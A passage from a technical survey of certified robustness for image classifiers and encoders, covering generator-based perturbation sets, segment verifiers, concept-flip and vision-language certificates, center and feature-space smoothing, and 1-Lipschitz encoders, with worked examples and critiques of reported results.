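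Wong and Kolter prove that a sufficiently well-trained model has both properties. The main step towards the first is an averaging argument. Suppose the squared reconstruction error, averaged over a Gaussian distribution of codes, is D, and take a ball that contains a share 1 − α of the Gaussian's probability. Some code in the ball has a squared error of at most D/(1 − α), because otherwise the codes in the ball alone would raise the average above D. For example, if D = 0.02 and the ball contains half the probability, some code in it has a squared error of at most 0.04. The average is over the encoder's Gaussian, but the perturbation ball is centred on the prior's mean, so the rest of the proof uses the training penalty to bound how much larger the ball has to be.

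The theorem applies to a pair (x, x̃) if the training objective reaches the stated thresholds for that pair. Checking this requires both images, so it is impossible for a change that has not yet been photographed.

Neither property prevents the set from containing unwanted images. Wong and Kolter illustrate this with a spike of height a and width 2/a². As a grows, the average error tends to zero but the maximum grows without limit. A generator can therefore have a low average error and still produce a badly wrong image from some code inside the ball.

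#### Corruption and lighting experiments

The CIFAR-10 experiments used 12 standard corruptions at their highest severity, including blur, snow, fog and JPEG compression. The validation procedure gave a full radius of 28. The experiments also tested radii of 2.7, 3.9 and 10.2, which contain about 25%, 50% and 75% of the corruption codes.

The first tests attacked classifiers by searching the latent ball for a code that changes the label. At radius 3.9, a normally trained classifier kept 17.8% accuracy, one trained on the corrupted images kept 37.2%, and one trained on attacks from the learned set kept 66.1%. These figures measure resistance to one search method and are not certificates.

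For certificates, Wong and Kolter used latent smoothing with 10,000 samples per image:

| σ | Accuracy on originals | On the 12 corruptions | On 3 unseen corruptions | Certified at 2.7 | Certified at 3.9 | Certified at 10.2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.84 | 93.8% | 92.5% | 84.2% | 34.7% | 0% | 0% |
| 1.22 | 94.0% | 92.6% | 83.9% | 66.1% | 15.3% | 0% |
| 3.19 | 86.7% | 84.7% | 65.0% | 86.7% | 39.4% | 0% |

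The 86.7% at radius 2.7 equals the ordinary accuracy in the same row. If the figure is correct, every correctly classified image was certified at that radius, which is possible but surprising, since fewer than half were certified at 3.9.

No image was certified at a radius of 10.2, which at σ = 3.19 requires all 10,000 votes to agree, and the full radius of 28 could not be certified at all. Wong and Kolter suggest that the noise moves the codes too far out. They put its typical length at 23, but that is the length for σ = 1 in a latent space of about 500 dimensions. For σ = 3.19 it is about 71, two and a half times the radius of the whole perturbation set. The smoothing theorem still holds at that distance, but the generator was never trained to produce sensible images from such codes.

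The lighting experiment used photographs of about a thousand scenes, each under 25 lighting conditions. The task was to label every pixel with its material, such as fabric or plastic. Under attacks at the full radius of 17, accuracy was 14.9% for a model trained under one fixed light, 27.1% for one trained on all the real lighting conditions, and 35.4% for one trained on attacks from the learned set. On real lighting changes without an attacker, the model trained on all the real lighting conditions was the most accurate, at 45.2%, compared with 41.7% for the model trained on attacks.

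#### Why a received image gets a different vote

The corruption certificates have a gap that also appeared with rotations. For an original x, the smoothed classifier votes on the images g(η, x), where η is random noise. The code here is the standardised one, called u above. The theorem proves that the vote on g(ζ + η, x) has the same winner for every ζ inside the certified radius.

Now suppose the corrupted image x′ = g(ζ, x) reaches a deployed system. The system doesn't have x, so it votes on g(η, x′), which are corrupted versions of an image that is already corrupted. The certificate covers this vote only if

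g(η, g(ζ, x)) = g(ζ + η, x).

This is the composition rule from the section on rotation and blur. Training doesn't enforce it, and there is little reason to expect blurring a foggy picture to give the same result as adding the codes for fog and blur. The prior network also computes a new mean and standard deviations from x′.

The percentages in the table are therefore correct for votes computed from the clean original, but they don't guarantee the system's prediction on a corrupted image. Such a guarantee would require either a bound on the composition error, as in Fischer and colleagues' method for rotations, or bound propagation through g and an ordinary classifier.

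### Following a line of codes through both networks

Bound propagation can fail on a generator because it encloses the generator's outputs in too large a set. Suppose one code produces a face turned to the left and another produces the same face turned to the right. The codes between them may produce faces at intermediate angles, which form a curve in pixel space. Most verifiers enclose such a curve in a convex set, which contains the straight line between any two of its points. The set therefore includes the pixel-by-pixel average of the two end images, a double exposure with two half-transparent faces. The proof fails if the classifier mislabels this average, even though the generator never produces it.

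Mirman, Gehr and Vechev (2020), in *Robustness Certification of Generative Models*, avoid this by following the curve itself. Their verifier, ApproxLine, starts from the line segment between two codes:

1. A linear layer turns a straight segment into another straight segment, so the verifier only has to compute the new endpoints.
2. The step max(0, v) bends a segment wherever one of its coordinates crosses zero. The verifier splits the segment at those points, and each piece stays straight.
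3. When there are too many pieces, the verifier replaces runs of short neighbouring pieces with a box and propagates the box with interval arithmetic.
4. At the output, the verifier checks whether every piece and every box has the required label.

For example, the segment from (1, 2) to (−1, 3) crosses zero in its first coordinate at (0, 2.5). The max(0, v) step turns it into two segments, one from (1, 2) to (0, 2.5) and another from (0, 2.5) to (0, 3).

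Without the boxes, the calculation is exact apart from rounding, but the number of pieces can grow exponentially with the number of layers. The boxes save memory, and the proof stays sound because they only enlarge the set. Smooth activations in the generator, such as a sigmoid at the output, would bend the pieces between the splits, so a verifier would have to enclose each curved piece.

The same calculation can bound the share of the segment that has a given label. Each piece is weighted by the share of codes it represents. Boxes that certainly have the label count towards both bounds, and boxes that might have it count only towards the upper bound.

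Mirman and colleagues tested the method on CelebA faces with a generator of about 74,000 neurons and a detector of about 25,000 that recognises 40 attributes, such as "bald" or "young". For 100 pairs of photographs with matching attributes, the average gap between the two bounds was below 0.002, and the computation took less than 30 seconds. A standard method based on convex sets was faster but proved nothing.

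For one photograph and its mirror image, at least 32 of the 40 attributes provably stayed the same for every code on the segment between their codes. In another test, 30 attributes stayed the same throughout as a code moved in the direction that adds a moustache. The detector's answer for "no beard" was constant on between 83.522% and 83.528% of the segment. These percentages are shares of a line of codes and don't measure how often such faces occur in reality.

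Mirman, Hägele and colleagues (2021), in *Robustness Certification with Generative Models*, developed the approach into a verifier called GenProve, which also gives both kinds of guarantee.

The certified segment begins at the generator's reconstruction of the photograph, which may differ from the photograph. The certificate covers every image the generator produces along the segment, but the proof doesn't establish that the intermediate images show a turning head. People can look at a few of them to check.

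### Choosing a direction for each change

Yuan and colleagues also certify segments of codes, but they choose the direction of each segment to produce one kind of change. Their system, GCERT, relies on two properties of the latent space, which they call independence and continuity.

Independence concerns the directions, which GCERT takes from the generator's Jacobian J. For a small step t in direction v,

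G(z + tv) ≈ G(z) + t·Jv.

The eigenvectors of JᵀJ with the largest eigenvalues are the directions that change the image most. They are perpendicular to each other, and so are the small image changes that they produce. The Jacobian can also be used to find a direction v that changes only the eyes of a face, by making Jv large at the pixels around the eyes and close to zero elsewhere. This holds only for small steps, because J changes along the segment, and a direction that begins by closing the eyes may later alter the mouth.

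Continuity concerns distances. For some constant C and every pair of codes, it requires

‖z − z′‖/C ≤ ‖G(z) − G(z′)‖ ≤ C·‖z − z′‖.

In the notation of the second section, this means m = 1/C and L_G = C. Yuan and colleagues add a penalty to the generator's training to keep these distances close to each other.

The verifier then passes the segment from z to z + tv through the generator and the classifier, splitting it wherever it bends. Because the calculation is exact, it either proves that the label is constant or finds a code where the label changes. Yuan and colleagues apply this method to changes such as weather effects, artistic styles and the opening or closing of eyes. They say most earlier certification research dealt with pixel-level changes and a few geometric and blurring operations.

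#### Does continuity make the segment complete?

The label proof does not depend on C. As the second section noted, C matters for the claim that the segment contains every stage of the intended change. Continuity alone does not establish that claim.

A generator that traces the half circle G(t) = (cos t, sin t), with t from 0 to π, satisfies the continuity condition with C = 1.57, because the ratio of image distance to code distance is between 0.64 and 1 for every pair of codes. If the real change moves the image in a straight line from (1, 0) to (−1, 0), the generator reproduces both endpoints exactly, but the real halfway image, (0, 0), is at distance 1 from every image it generates. A bound on C therefore controls how fast generated images change but doesn't guarantee that they follow the real change.

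More training on the penalty would not solve this. If the penalty were zero for every pair, G would preserve all distances up to scale, so by the midpoint proof in the previous section it would be affine. The code halfway between the codes of two faces would then produce the pixelwise average of the two images. A useful generator must therefore have a nonzero penalty for some pairs.

A small penalty doesn't prove a value of C either, because training uses only a sample of pairs. If one kind of input makes up one in 10,000 inputs, a check of C on 10,000 sampled inputs has a 37% chance of including none of that kind.

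The segment also covers only a narrow set of changes. Certificates for closing the eyes and for adding snow don't cover a snowy picture with closed eyes, because its code lies on neither segment. They also don't cover most single-pixel edits, which take an image outside the generator's range.

A generator may never have learned the change that matters in deployment, in which case the certificate doesn't cover that change. This doesn't invalidate the label proof, because every certificate is limited to a stated set. A rotation certificate doesn't cover fog either, and a user who needs fog can add foggy photographs to the generator's training data and certify again. But unlike a formula for rotation, a generator's weights don't make it clear which images the certificate leaves out, so a learned set needs a separate test of what it contains.

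### Flipping named concepts

An entry in a latent code usually doesn't correspond to a named concept, so a latent radius is hard to interpret. *Interpretable but Fragile?* (Zhang, Hu and colleagues, 2026) uses a generator with an extra layer in which each pair of numbers represents a named concept that is either present or absent. Swapping the two numbers adds or removes the concept, and the rest of the generator produces the resulting image.

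One study compares an ordinary image classifier with a concept bottleneck model, which first predicts concepts and then derives the label from them. Designers use such models because people can inspect the concepts behind a prediction. Both use ResNet-50 as their underlying network.

The method certifies two kinds of change. For changes to the code, it uses latent smoothing with Gaussian noise. For changes to the concepts, the noise flips each concept independently with probability ρ_c, and the certified radius is the number of concepts an attacker may flip.

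The second certificate has a simple worst case. Let ρ_c = 0.2, and suppose the attacker flips one concept. Before the attack, the noise leaves that concept unchanged 80% of the time. Afterwards, it has its original value only 20% of the time. Suppose the winning label has 87.5% of the votes, made up of all the cases with the original value and 7.5 percentage points of the other 20. After the flip, its share can fall to

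0.2 + (0.075/0.2) × 0.8 = 0.5.

If one rival receives all the remaining votes, a certificate for a single flip therefore requires the winner to have more than 87.5%.

The datasets are CUB, which has photographs of 200 bird species, with 15 concepts, and RIVAL-10, which has ten broad categories such as those in CIFAR-10, with 18 concepts. Each result averages five samples of 200 generated images, with 1,000 noisy copies per image. For changes to the code, the results were:

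| Dataset | σ | Ordinary classifier: accuracy | Average radius | Concept model: accuracy | Average radius |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CUB | 0.05 | 88.4% | 0.075 | 84.9% | 0.067 |
| CUB | 0.10 | 81.7% | 0.103 | 77.2% | 0.092 |
| CUB | 0.30 | 62.4% | 0.126 | 57.1% | 0.118 |
| RIVAL-10 | 0.10 | 100% | 0.246 | 100% | 0.246 |
| RIVAL-10 | 0.30 | 100% | 0.738 | 100% | 0.738 |

Generated images have no true label, so Zhang and colleagues kept only those on which the two classifiers agreed and treated the shared prediction as the label. Their average radius excludes images that the smoothed classifier got wrong or abstained on, whereas many other papers count them as zero. On RIVAL-10, both classifiers have a radius of about 2.46σ at every noise level, with almost no variation between images. Nearly all the votes were probably unanimous, in which case the number of noise samples limited the radius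 and the experiment can't distinguish the two classifiers.

For concept flips, the average certified radius on RIVAL-10 with ρ_c = 0.2 was 3.00 flips for the ordinary classifier and 3.08 for the concept model. On CUB, it was below 0.01 for both models, so almost no image had a certificate for even one flip. This is consistent with the unsmoothed results, in which flipping one random concept changed 43% of the ordinary classifier's predictions and 45% of the concept model's.

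A low radius on CUB is not necessarily a fault, because concepts such as colour and bill shape help distinguish bird species. Flipping one may turn the picture into one of a different species, in which case the label should change. A certificate that the label stays the same would then be evidence of excessive invariance.

The models also ranked differently under certification than under attack. The concept model had smaller certified latent radii than the ordinary classifier on CUB, but it was more resistant to latent attacks and less resistant to concept attacks. Zhang and colleagues conclude that, for generated images, concept bottlenecks shift a classifier's sensitivity from one kind of change to another without reducing it in general.

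### Where the generated set differs from reality

The original image may not belong to its own perturbation set. An encoder and generator usually reconstruct an image x imperfectly, so the certificate covers the reconstruction G(z), where z is the code for x, and the classifier f may label x differently. The reconstruction error ‖x − G(z)‖ is easy to compute for each image. An invertible generator removes this error, apart from rounding, because every image then has an exact code.

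The perturbation set produced by a conditional generator can also exclude the original image x. Wong and Kolter got their best results by training on pairs in which the second image was always corrupted, so the model never had to learn to reproduce x unchanged. When they included the originals as targets, the radius needed on the validation set rose from 28 to 34.

Real changes may also lie outside the set. Wong and Kolter report an average squared error of 0.005 between a corrupted test image and the closest image found in the set. The figure is an average over pixel values. If those values run from 0 to 1, the corresponding l_2 distance for a CIFAR-10 image is

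√(0.005 × 3,072) ≈ 3.9,

more than three times the running pixel radius of 1.16. The generated fog may look like the real fog, but a certificate for one doesn't automatically cover the other.

One can test coverage on held-out pairs of original and changed images. For each pair, one searches the latent ball for a code that decodes to an image within a chosen distance τ of the real changed image. Finding such a code proves that the change is covered to within τ, but a failed search may only mean that the search missed one. If the search succeeds for all 300 pairs in an independent sample, then with 95% confidence at least 99% of changes from the same source are covered to within τ. This result applies only to that source, so photographs from a different camera or climate need a new test.

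Latent distance may not measure the size of a change. In Wong and Kolter's model, a radius of 5 contains all the defocus blur, motion blur and JPEG compression but no fog, frost or snow, even though all the corruptions have the highest severity. Reducing the radius from 28 to 5 therefore removes whole types of corruption rather than keeping every type in a milder form. A user can't tell whether a certificate at radius 5 covers light fog without checking where light fog lies in the latent space.

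A large radius can also admit images that have little to do with the intended change. A search within the full radius of 28 found generated images with an average squared error of 0.17 from a given corrupted image, or an l_2 distance of about 23. Some difference is expected because the set includes both snow and blur. But a change of this size also removed the tennis ball from the ImageNet photograph in the first section, so someone should inspect the most extreme images before treating every image in the set as a version of the original.

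### An error budget in pixels

These errors can be combined if the classifier has a pixel certificate. Suppose f has a certified l_2 radius R at x, and let

- e be the reconstruction error, ‖x − G(z)‖;
- L_G be a proved Lipschitz constant for the generator on the latent ball of radius ρ;
- c be the coverage error, the distance from the real changed image x̃ to the nearest image in the generated set.

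Then f gives x̃ the same label as x if

e + L_G·ρ + c < R.

*Proof.* Let G(z + ζ) be the generated image nearest to x̃. The distance from x to x̃ is at most the sum of the distances from x to G(z), from G(z) to G(z + ζ), and from G(z + ζ) to x̃. These are at most e, L_G·ρ and c, respectively.

With R = 1.16, e = 0.5, c = 0.3 and L_G = 10, the latent radius must be below 0.036. If the reconstruction error alone exceeds 1.16, no latent radius works.

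Computing the pixel certificate at G(z) instead of x uses the budget better. The certificate then covers the original if e < R and the changed image if L_G·ρ + c < R. With the same numbers, ρ can be as large as 0.086.

The reconstruction error can be measured on the image at hand, but L_G requires a proof, and the second section showed that proved constants for generators can be in the millions. The coverage error of a future change is unknown, so tests on fresh pairs can only show how often it stays below a chosen value.

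Meeting the budget shows only that certain real changes are small enough to lie inside the original pixel ball. It doesn't extend the certificate beyond that ball. Covering larger changes requires a certificate that also holds for generated images farther from x.

### Adding a pixel ball around every generated image

One such certificate covers the thicker set

{G(z + ζ) + δ : ‖ζ‖ ≤ ρ, ‖δ‖₂ ≤ τ},

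which contains a pixel ball of radius τ around every generated image. The original belongs to this set if e ≤ τ, and a real changed image belongs to it if c ≤ τ. The two errors no longer add up, and the distance L_G·ρ that the generator moves the image no longer counts against the pixel radius.

If the classifier's scores have a known Lipschitz constant L, the margin certificate from the first section covers the extra ball around each generated image. If bound propagation proves that the winning label leads every rival by at least M on the whole generated set, the label stays the same within M/(√2·L) of every generated image. For example, M = 0.5 and L = 1 give τ = 0.35. Any verifier that can bound the score difference through G and f can supply M. Alternatively, the verifier can take δ as a second input and add it to the generator's output before the classifier. This doesn't require a Lipschitz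 constant, but the bounds become loose again, as they do when bound propagation is used on pixel balls.

For a classifier smoothed with pixel noise, Li and colleagues' method for rotations suggests another construction. Divide a segment of codes of length 2 into N equal parts and certify the generated image at the midpoint of each part. Every code on the segment is then within 1/N of a midpoint, so every generated image is within L_G/N of a certified one. If all the midpoints have the same label and a radius of at least R, the thicker set is certified as long as

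L_G/N + τ < R.

With L_G = 10, R = 1.16 and τ = 0.5, this requires 16 midpoints, and the permitted failure probability must be divided among them. The certificate applies to an ordinary pixel-smoothed classifier that takes an image as input, so the system needs neither a code nor the original image at deployment.

This works for a segment but not for a ball in a high-dimensional latent space. With the same numbers, each certified image covers codes within 0.066 of its own, so covering a latent ball of radius 1 in 25 dimensions would take at least 15²⁵ (about 10²⁹) certified images. The method is therefore realistic for changes with one or two parameters, but a full latent ball still requires bound propagation.

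The generator's error also has to fit within a pixel ball small enough to certify. A radius of τ = 1.16 allows an average squared error of about 0.00044 per pixel value, roughly a tenth of the 0.005 that Wong and Kolter report for corruptions. At 108/255, the largest radius that Hu and colleagues report for their deterministic CIFAR-10 certificates, the error would have to fall to about 0.00006.

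## Certificates computed on an encoder's features

An encoder E turns an image x into a list of features E(x), and a small classifier, called a head, turns those features into a label. Adding noise to the features, or bounding how fast the head's scores can change, certifies the label for every feature vector within some distance r of E(x).

If E has a proved Lipschitz constant L, the certificate also holds for every image within r/L of x, as the second section showed. Without a proved constant, the certificate applies only to the head.

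In *Compact Circulant Layers with Spectral Priors*, Margaryan and Hamelryck (2026) trained several heads on the 2,048 features of a frozen CIFAR-10 encoder. One head starts with a circulant layer, which multiplies each Fourier coefficient of the features by a learned number, so the layer's Lipschitz constant is exactly the largest absolute value among those numbers. This head matched an ordinary one at 97.1% accuracy with about a third of the weights, and it had larger certified radii in feature space. The comparison is fair because both heads use the same features. But these radii don't convert to pixel radii, and Margaryan and Hamelryck call their bounds geometric diagnostics rather than robustness guarantees. Niazi and colleagues' manifold smoothing would have the same limit if someone added the noise to image embeddings instead of pixels.

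### Directions defined by text

A vision-language model such as CLIP has one encoder for images and another for text. Training gives an image and its caption similar embeddings, which are feature vectors of length 1. To classify an image, the model compares the image's embedding with the embeddings of prompts such as "a photo of a gyoza" and picks the label whose prompt has the highest cosine similarity to the image. Because the embeddings have length 1, their cosine similarity equals their dot product.

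Yang, Montague and colleagues (2026), in *Semantic Robustness Certification for Vision-Language Models*, use text to choose which embeddings to certify:

1. Write two prompts that differ in one attribute, such as "a photo of gyoza" and "a photo of triangular gyoza". Their embeddings span a plane.
2. Split the image's embedding into a part in this plane, with length s, and a perpendicular part z⊥.
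3. Rotate the part in the plane towards the second prompt and leave z⊥ unchanged.

If e₁ and e₂ are perpendicular vectors of length 1 in the plane, the embedding at angle φ is

γ(φ) = s(cos φ·e₁ + sin φ·e₂) + z⊥.

The score difference between any two labels then has the form A cos φ + B sin φ + C, where A, B and C are known numbers. The label can change only where one of these differences is zero, and a formula gives those angles. For example, 0.03 cos φ − 0.04 sin φ + 0.02 first reaches zero at about 60 degrees. Sorting the zeros for all pairs of labels divides the arc into intervals on which the label is constant. The calculation is exact, and unlike the generator-based methods, it needs no training data for each kind of change.

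For one picture of gyoza, the label stays the same for the first 77% of the way to "triangular" and then becomes "samosa". On the way to "soft", it becomes "dumplings" after 63% of the way.

#### From the arc to real images

The proof covers an arc of embeddings. It doesn't show that a photograph of more triangular gyoza, or any other image, has an embedding on that arc.

Yang and colleagues allow for this with a misalignment budget δ. The predicted label also holds for every embedding within δ of γ(φ) if its score exceeds each other label's score by more than δ times the distance between the two labels' embeddings. For example, if the scores differ by 0.05 and the two labels' embeddings have a cosine similarity of 0.8, the embeddings are 0.63 apart and δ can be at most 0.079.

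The paper defines δ as a bound on the distance between matching images and texts, which can be too large to use. An image and a caption with a cosine similarity of 0.3 are 1.18 apart, and no label can pass the test once δ reaches 1. The certificate depends instead on the distance from the arc to the embedding of the changed image. Yang and colleagues test a range of chosen budgets rather than estimating this distance.

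They do provide indirect evidence for the link. They assembled sequences of images in which one attribute changes gradually, fitted an arc to each sequence's embeddings, and measured the share of the arc on which the label stayed the same. They then compared this share with the one for the text-defined arc. On sequences generated by multimodal models, the two shares differed on average by 0 to 9.6 percentage points, depending on the dataset and attribute. A baseline that blends the first and last images pixel by pixel was off by 8.4 to 19.3 points. On real photographs, the text-defined arc was off by up to 26.8 points, with the largest error for changes of viewpoint in pictures of aircraft.

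Even a small difference is weak evidence. Two arcs can have the same share of unchanged labels but change label in different places, and a difference of zero may mean that no label changed on either arc. CLIP also helped to order the real photographs, so the way it represents "more triangular" affects both sides of the comparison. Yang and colleagues warn against treating the certificates as guarantees for arbitrary real-world changes or for safety-critical use.

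### Bounding the encoder around one image

A feature certificate can cover real inputs without a global constant L if there is a local bound on how far the features move near the given input. *Center Smoothing* (2021) provides such a bound by extending randomized smoothing from labels to vectors. Given a function F and an input z, it adds noise to z many times and returns the centre of the smallest ball that contains at least half of F's outputs.

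To see why this centre is stable, suppose that for every input z′ within ε of z, the ball of radius R around the centre for z contains more than half of the noisy outputs for z′. The smallest ball containing at least half of those outputs then has a radius of at most R. The two balls must overlap because their shares of the outputs add up to more than 100%, so their centres are at most 2R apart.

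The ordinary smoothing theorem gives a suitable R if we treat "inside the ball" as a label. A ball that contains a share p of the outputs at z also contains more than half of the outputs at z′ if p is above Φ(ε/σ). For ε = σ, the ball has to contain slightly more than 84% of the outputs at z.

Peychev, Ruoss and colleagues (2021), in *Latent Space Smoothing for Individually Fair Representations*, combine this bound with a smoothed head. Their method, LASSI, certifies individual fairness, which requires a system to treat similar people similarly. For example, photographs of people who differ only in skin tone should receive the same label. The method works as follows:

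1. Glow, the invertible generator mentioned earlier, turns the photograph into a code z.
2. An attribute vector a describes the change. One choice is the average code of faces with pale skin minus the average code of faces without it. The set of similar people consists of all codes z + t·a with |t| ≤ ε.
3. A network R turns codes into features. Center smoothing finds a centre for z and a distance d such that the smoothed features of every code in the set lie within d of that centre.
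4. Ordinary smoothing of the head gives a certified radius r around the same centre.
5. If r is greater than d, everyone in the set receives the same label.

With noise of σ = 0.5 on the features and p_A = 0.99, r is 1.16. The certificate then holds if d is 0.8 but not if it is 1.3. Both d and r are statistical bounds, so their failure probabilities add up.

Because Glow is invertible, LASSI avoids a problem that affected Wong and Kolter's corruption certificates. If the system receives the altered photograph, it recovers the code z + t·a up to rounding error, so the proof covers its vote.

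The two parts of the proof can also come from different organisations. One trains R and publishes the centre and d, and another trains a head for its own task and only has to compare r with d. To keep d small, Peychev and colleagues train R to reduce the largest feature distance found among random points on the segment. They report that this increases certified individual fairness by up to 90% without much effect on accuracy.

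The guarantee depends on how well the attribute vector isolates the attribute. If moving along the "pale skin" vector also changes hair colour, the set contains these combined changes and may not contain a change in skin tone alone. Peychev and colleagues assign the choice of generator, vector and ε to a regulator, who would have to inspect the images along the segment.

### Averaging the features of noisy images

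*Feature-Space Smoothing* adds noise to the pixels, so its guarantee applies directly to images. Let f(x) be the encoder's features, scaled to length 1, and let f̂(x) be their average over noisy copies of x. Let c be the average cosine similarity between the features of the noisy copies and f(x), and let S = (1 + c)/2. Then for every image x′ within l_2 distance ε of x,

cos(f̂(x′), f(x)) ≥ 2Φ(Φ⁻¹(S) − ε/σ) − 1,

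provided that Φ⁻¹(S) is greater than ε/σ. The proof is the one for label probabilities, with S taking the place of the probability.

For example, if c = 0.9 and σ = 0.5, a change of length 0.25 leaves a cosine similarity of at least 0.75. The similarity stays above 0.5 for changes of length up to 0.485.

Ordinary encoders are too sensitive to noise for this to give useful radii. The researchers therefore add a denoiser before the encoder and a small correction network after it, leaving the encoder unchanged. They tested three encoders on 2,500 photographs from 50 ImageNet classes with σ = 0.5. The table gives the certified radii for a cosine similarity of at least 0.5, and the share of images certified at two radii.

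| Encoder | Average radius, encoder alone | Average radius, with added networks | Certified at 0.25, with added networks | Certified at 0.50, with added networks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP | 0.101 | 0.455 | 94.3% | 37.2% |
| SigLIP 2 | 0.134 | 0.514 | 98.1% | 56.4% |
| EVA-CLIP | 0.009 | 0.363 | 74.0% | 22.0% |

These radii use an estimate of S from 10,000 samples, whereas the paper's ordinary smoothing baseline uses a lower confidence bound. Applying Hoeffding's inequality with a 0.1% failure probability would lower the estimate by 0.019, which would reduce the radius in the example above from 0.485 to 0.41.

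#### From features to predictions

A cosine guarantee preserves a prediction if the features can't cross a decision boundary without violating it. Suppose an image has similarity a₁ to the best-matching caption and a₂ to a rival, and the two captions have similarity ρ to each other. The best caption stays ahead of this rival as long as the cosine between the old and new features is above

√(1 − (a₁ − a₂)²/(2(1 − ρ))).

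With a₁ = 0.30, a₂ = 0.25 and ρ = 0.8, this threshold is 0.997. Certifying even a tiny radius then requires noisy copies of the image to have an average similarity to the original above 0.997.

Captions are often this close together, so caption retrieval is hard to certify. On the COCO dataset with σ = 0.25, SigLIP 2 ranked a correct caption first for 67.7% of images, but certified accuracy was only 27.3% at radius 0.125 and 20.6% at 0.25.

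Classification into 50 ImageNet classes is easier because the classes are farther apart. With σ = 0.5, SigLIP 2 reached a certified accuracy of 81.3% at radius 0.5 and 64.0% at radius 1.0. Ordinary smoothing of the same encoder gave 80.9% and 67.6%, so certifying through the features lowered certified accuracy by only 3.6 points at radius 1.0 and not at all at radius 0.5.

The average radius for these predictions was 1.14, compared with 0.514 for the features. The paper attributes the increase to the distance between classes, but that can explain only part of it, because lowering the required cosine from 0.5 to 0 adds σΦ⁻¹(0.75) ≈ 0.34 to a radius. The rest probably comes from measuring S on the output of a trained head instead of on the encoder's features. If so, each new head requires a new measurement of S.

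#### Models that write text

Multimodal models such as LLaVA feed image features into a language model to write an answer. No simple formula links feature similarity to that answer, so *Feature-Space Smoothing* tests these models only with attacks. Under the strongest of three attacks, smoothing the encoder raised LLaVA's classification accuracy from 3.8% to 87.2%. The smoothing averaged only eight noisy copies, which added about 0.36 seconds per image.

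The certificate doesn't explain this result. The attacks could change every pixel value by up to 16/255, which allows an l_2 length of about 24 for a 224 × 224 colour image. In a separate test, an attack aimed directly at CLIP's smoothed features pushed the similarity below 0.5 for nearly 95% of images at a length of only 8. The LLaVA results are good evidence of resistance to those three attacks, but a different attack might do much better.

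### Encoders with a built-in constant

Another approach is to design the encoder so that L is known before training. The usual bound, the product of the layers' constants, can be very loose. For example, the layers diag(10, 0.1) and diag(0.1, 10) each have L = 10, so the product is 100, but applying one after the other leaves every distance unchanged. The product can be loose even when each layer's constant is known exactly, as it is for Margaryan and Hamelryck's circulant layers. Orthogonal layers avoid this problem because they preserve length in every direction.

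The network of Hu and colleagues, LipNeXt, consists of blocks with the following steps:

1. Add a learned pattern that marks each pixel's position. Adding the same pattern to every image changes no distances.
2. Mix the channels at each pixel with an orthogonal matrix.
3. Shift a quarter of the channels by one pixel, with equal numbers going up, down, left and right. Pixels that leave on one side re-enter on the other.
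4. Undo the mixing and apply another orthogonal matrix.
5. Add a constant to each channel and take the absolute value of three quarters of the channels.

None of these steps increases the distance between two inputs, and neither does the final pooling step, which replaces each channel with its l_2 norm over the image. The encoder therefore has Lipschitz constant L = 1.

The shifts replace ordinary convolutions because a small single-channel kernel that preserves every distance has only one nonzero weight (see the section on nonlinear maps). To preserve distances, a kernel must be perpendicular to every shifted copy of itself. If a small kernel on a row of pixels had two or more nonzero weights, one could shift it until only the first and last of them overlapped. Their product would have to be zero, which is impossible because neither weight is zero. The theorem as printed omits the condition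 that the kernel is small, but it needs that condition because, on a ring of four pixels, the kernel (½, ½, ½, −½) preserves every distance with four nonzero weights.

The shifts move information between pixels, and removing them lowered accuracy on CIFAR-10 from 85.0% to 62.2%. Shifting every channel gave 79.0%, possibly because the network then loses information about original positions.

Convolutions that mix several channels have more freedom. Lai and colleagues build them from matrices of the form

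W = I − 2V(VᵀV)⁻¹Vᵀ.

W negates the part of a vector that lies in the span of V's columns and leaves the rest unchanged, so the vector's length stays the same. Applying such a matrix to the channels at each frequency gives a distance-preserving convolution that can do more than shift pixels.

#### Checking the constant in the finished network

Rounding and approximation can push L above 1. Lai and colleagues note that one earlier method cuts off an infinite series and can produce layers that stretch distances. Another uses an iterative calculation that sometimes failed to give orthogonal matrices, even in 64-bit arithmetic. Hu and colleagues also cut a series short to save time, but they reset each matrix to the nearest orthogonal one after every pass through the training data.

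Small errors compound in a deep network. A LipNeXt model with 32 blocks applies 96 of these matrices in a row. If each stretched distances by 0.1%, the bound would be 1.001⁹⁶ ≈ 1.10 and every certified radius would be about 9% smaller. Computing the largest singular value of each final matrix shows whether it stretches distances.

### A perceptual distance with a certificate

A known Lipschitz constant is also useful for an encoder that measures similarity instead of assigning labels. Perceptual metrics compare the features of two images to estimate how similar they look to people. *LipSim* (2023) shows that DreamSim, then the leading metric of this kind, is vulnerable to adversarial perturbations, and proposes a replacement based on a 1-Lipschitz encoder.

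Cosine similarity usually requires scaling the features to length 1, which can greatly increase the distances between them. The vectors (0.01, 0) and (0, 0.01) are 0.014 apart, but after scaling they are 1.41 apart. *LipSim* instead projects the features onto the unit ball. This shortens vectors longer than 1 and leaves the others unchanged, so it never increases a distance.

The certificate concerns changes to a reference image. A standard test asks which of two candidates, A or B, looks more like the reference x. Let a and b be the candidates' feature directions, with length 1, and let f(x) be the projected features of x. The metric chooses A if f(x)·(a − b) is positive. A pixel change of length ‖δ‖₂ alters this number by at most ‖a − b‖·‖δ‖₂, so the choice stays the same within a radius of

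f(x)·(a − b)/‖a − b‖.

If f(x) has a dot product of 0.8 with a and 0.6 with b, and a·b = 0.5, the radius is 0.2. This calculation keeps both candidates fixed, so the radius may not hold against an attacker who can also alter A or B.

The proof doesn't establish that people would agree with the metric's choice. It also doesn't certify a classifier on all images that *LipSim* rates as similar to x. That would require a lower constant m, and very different images can share the same features.

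### The cost of a small constant

A 1-Lipschitz encoder can separate similar images only to a limited extent. Suppose two training images with different labels are 0.5 apart. The score difference between those labels can change by at most √2 × 0.5 ≈ 0.71 from one image to the other, so the two images can't both have margins above 0.35. An ordinary network has no such limit and can reduce its training loss by making both margins very large. Lai and colleagues prove a more general result linking the limited complexity of Lipschitz networks to a lower bound on their training loss.

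The effect on ImageNet accuracy is large. The two-billion-parameter LipNeXt has an ordinary accuracy of 57.0% when trained for a radius of 36/255 and 41.0% when trained for a radius of 1, compared with 74.4% for the undefended network in Li and colleagues' ImageNet experiments. LipNeXt's certified accuracy is 41.2% at radius 36/255 and, as given in the first section, 22.4% at radius 1.

Larger models recover some of the loss. In tests on 400 ImageNet classes, making a 32-block network four times as wide raised its certified accuracy at radius 1 from 22.9% to 30.0%. At a fixed width, increasing the depth from 32 to 128 blocks raised that accuracy only from 26.2% to 26.8%.

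The constant has to be built in before training, so this approach can't be applied to an existing encoder such as CLIP. Hu and colleagues leave training on large image-caption datasets to future work.

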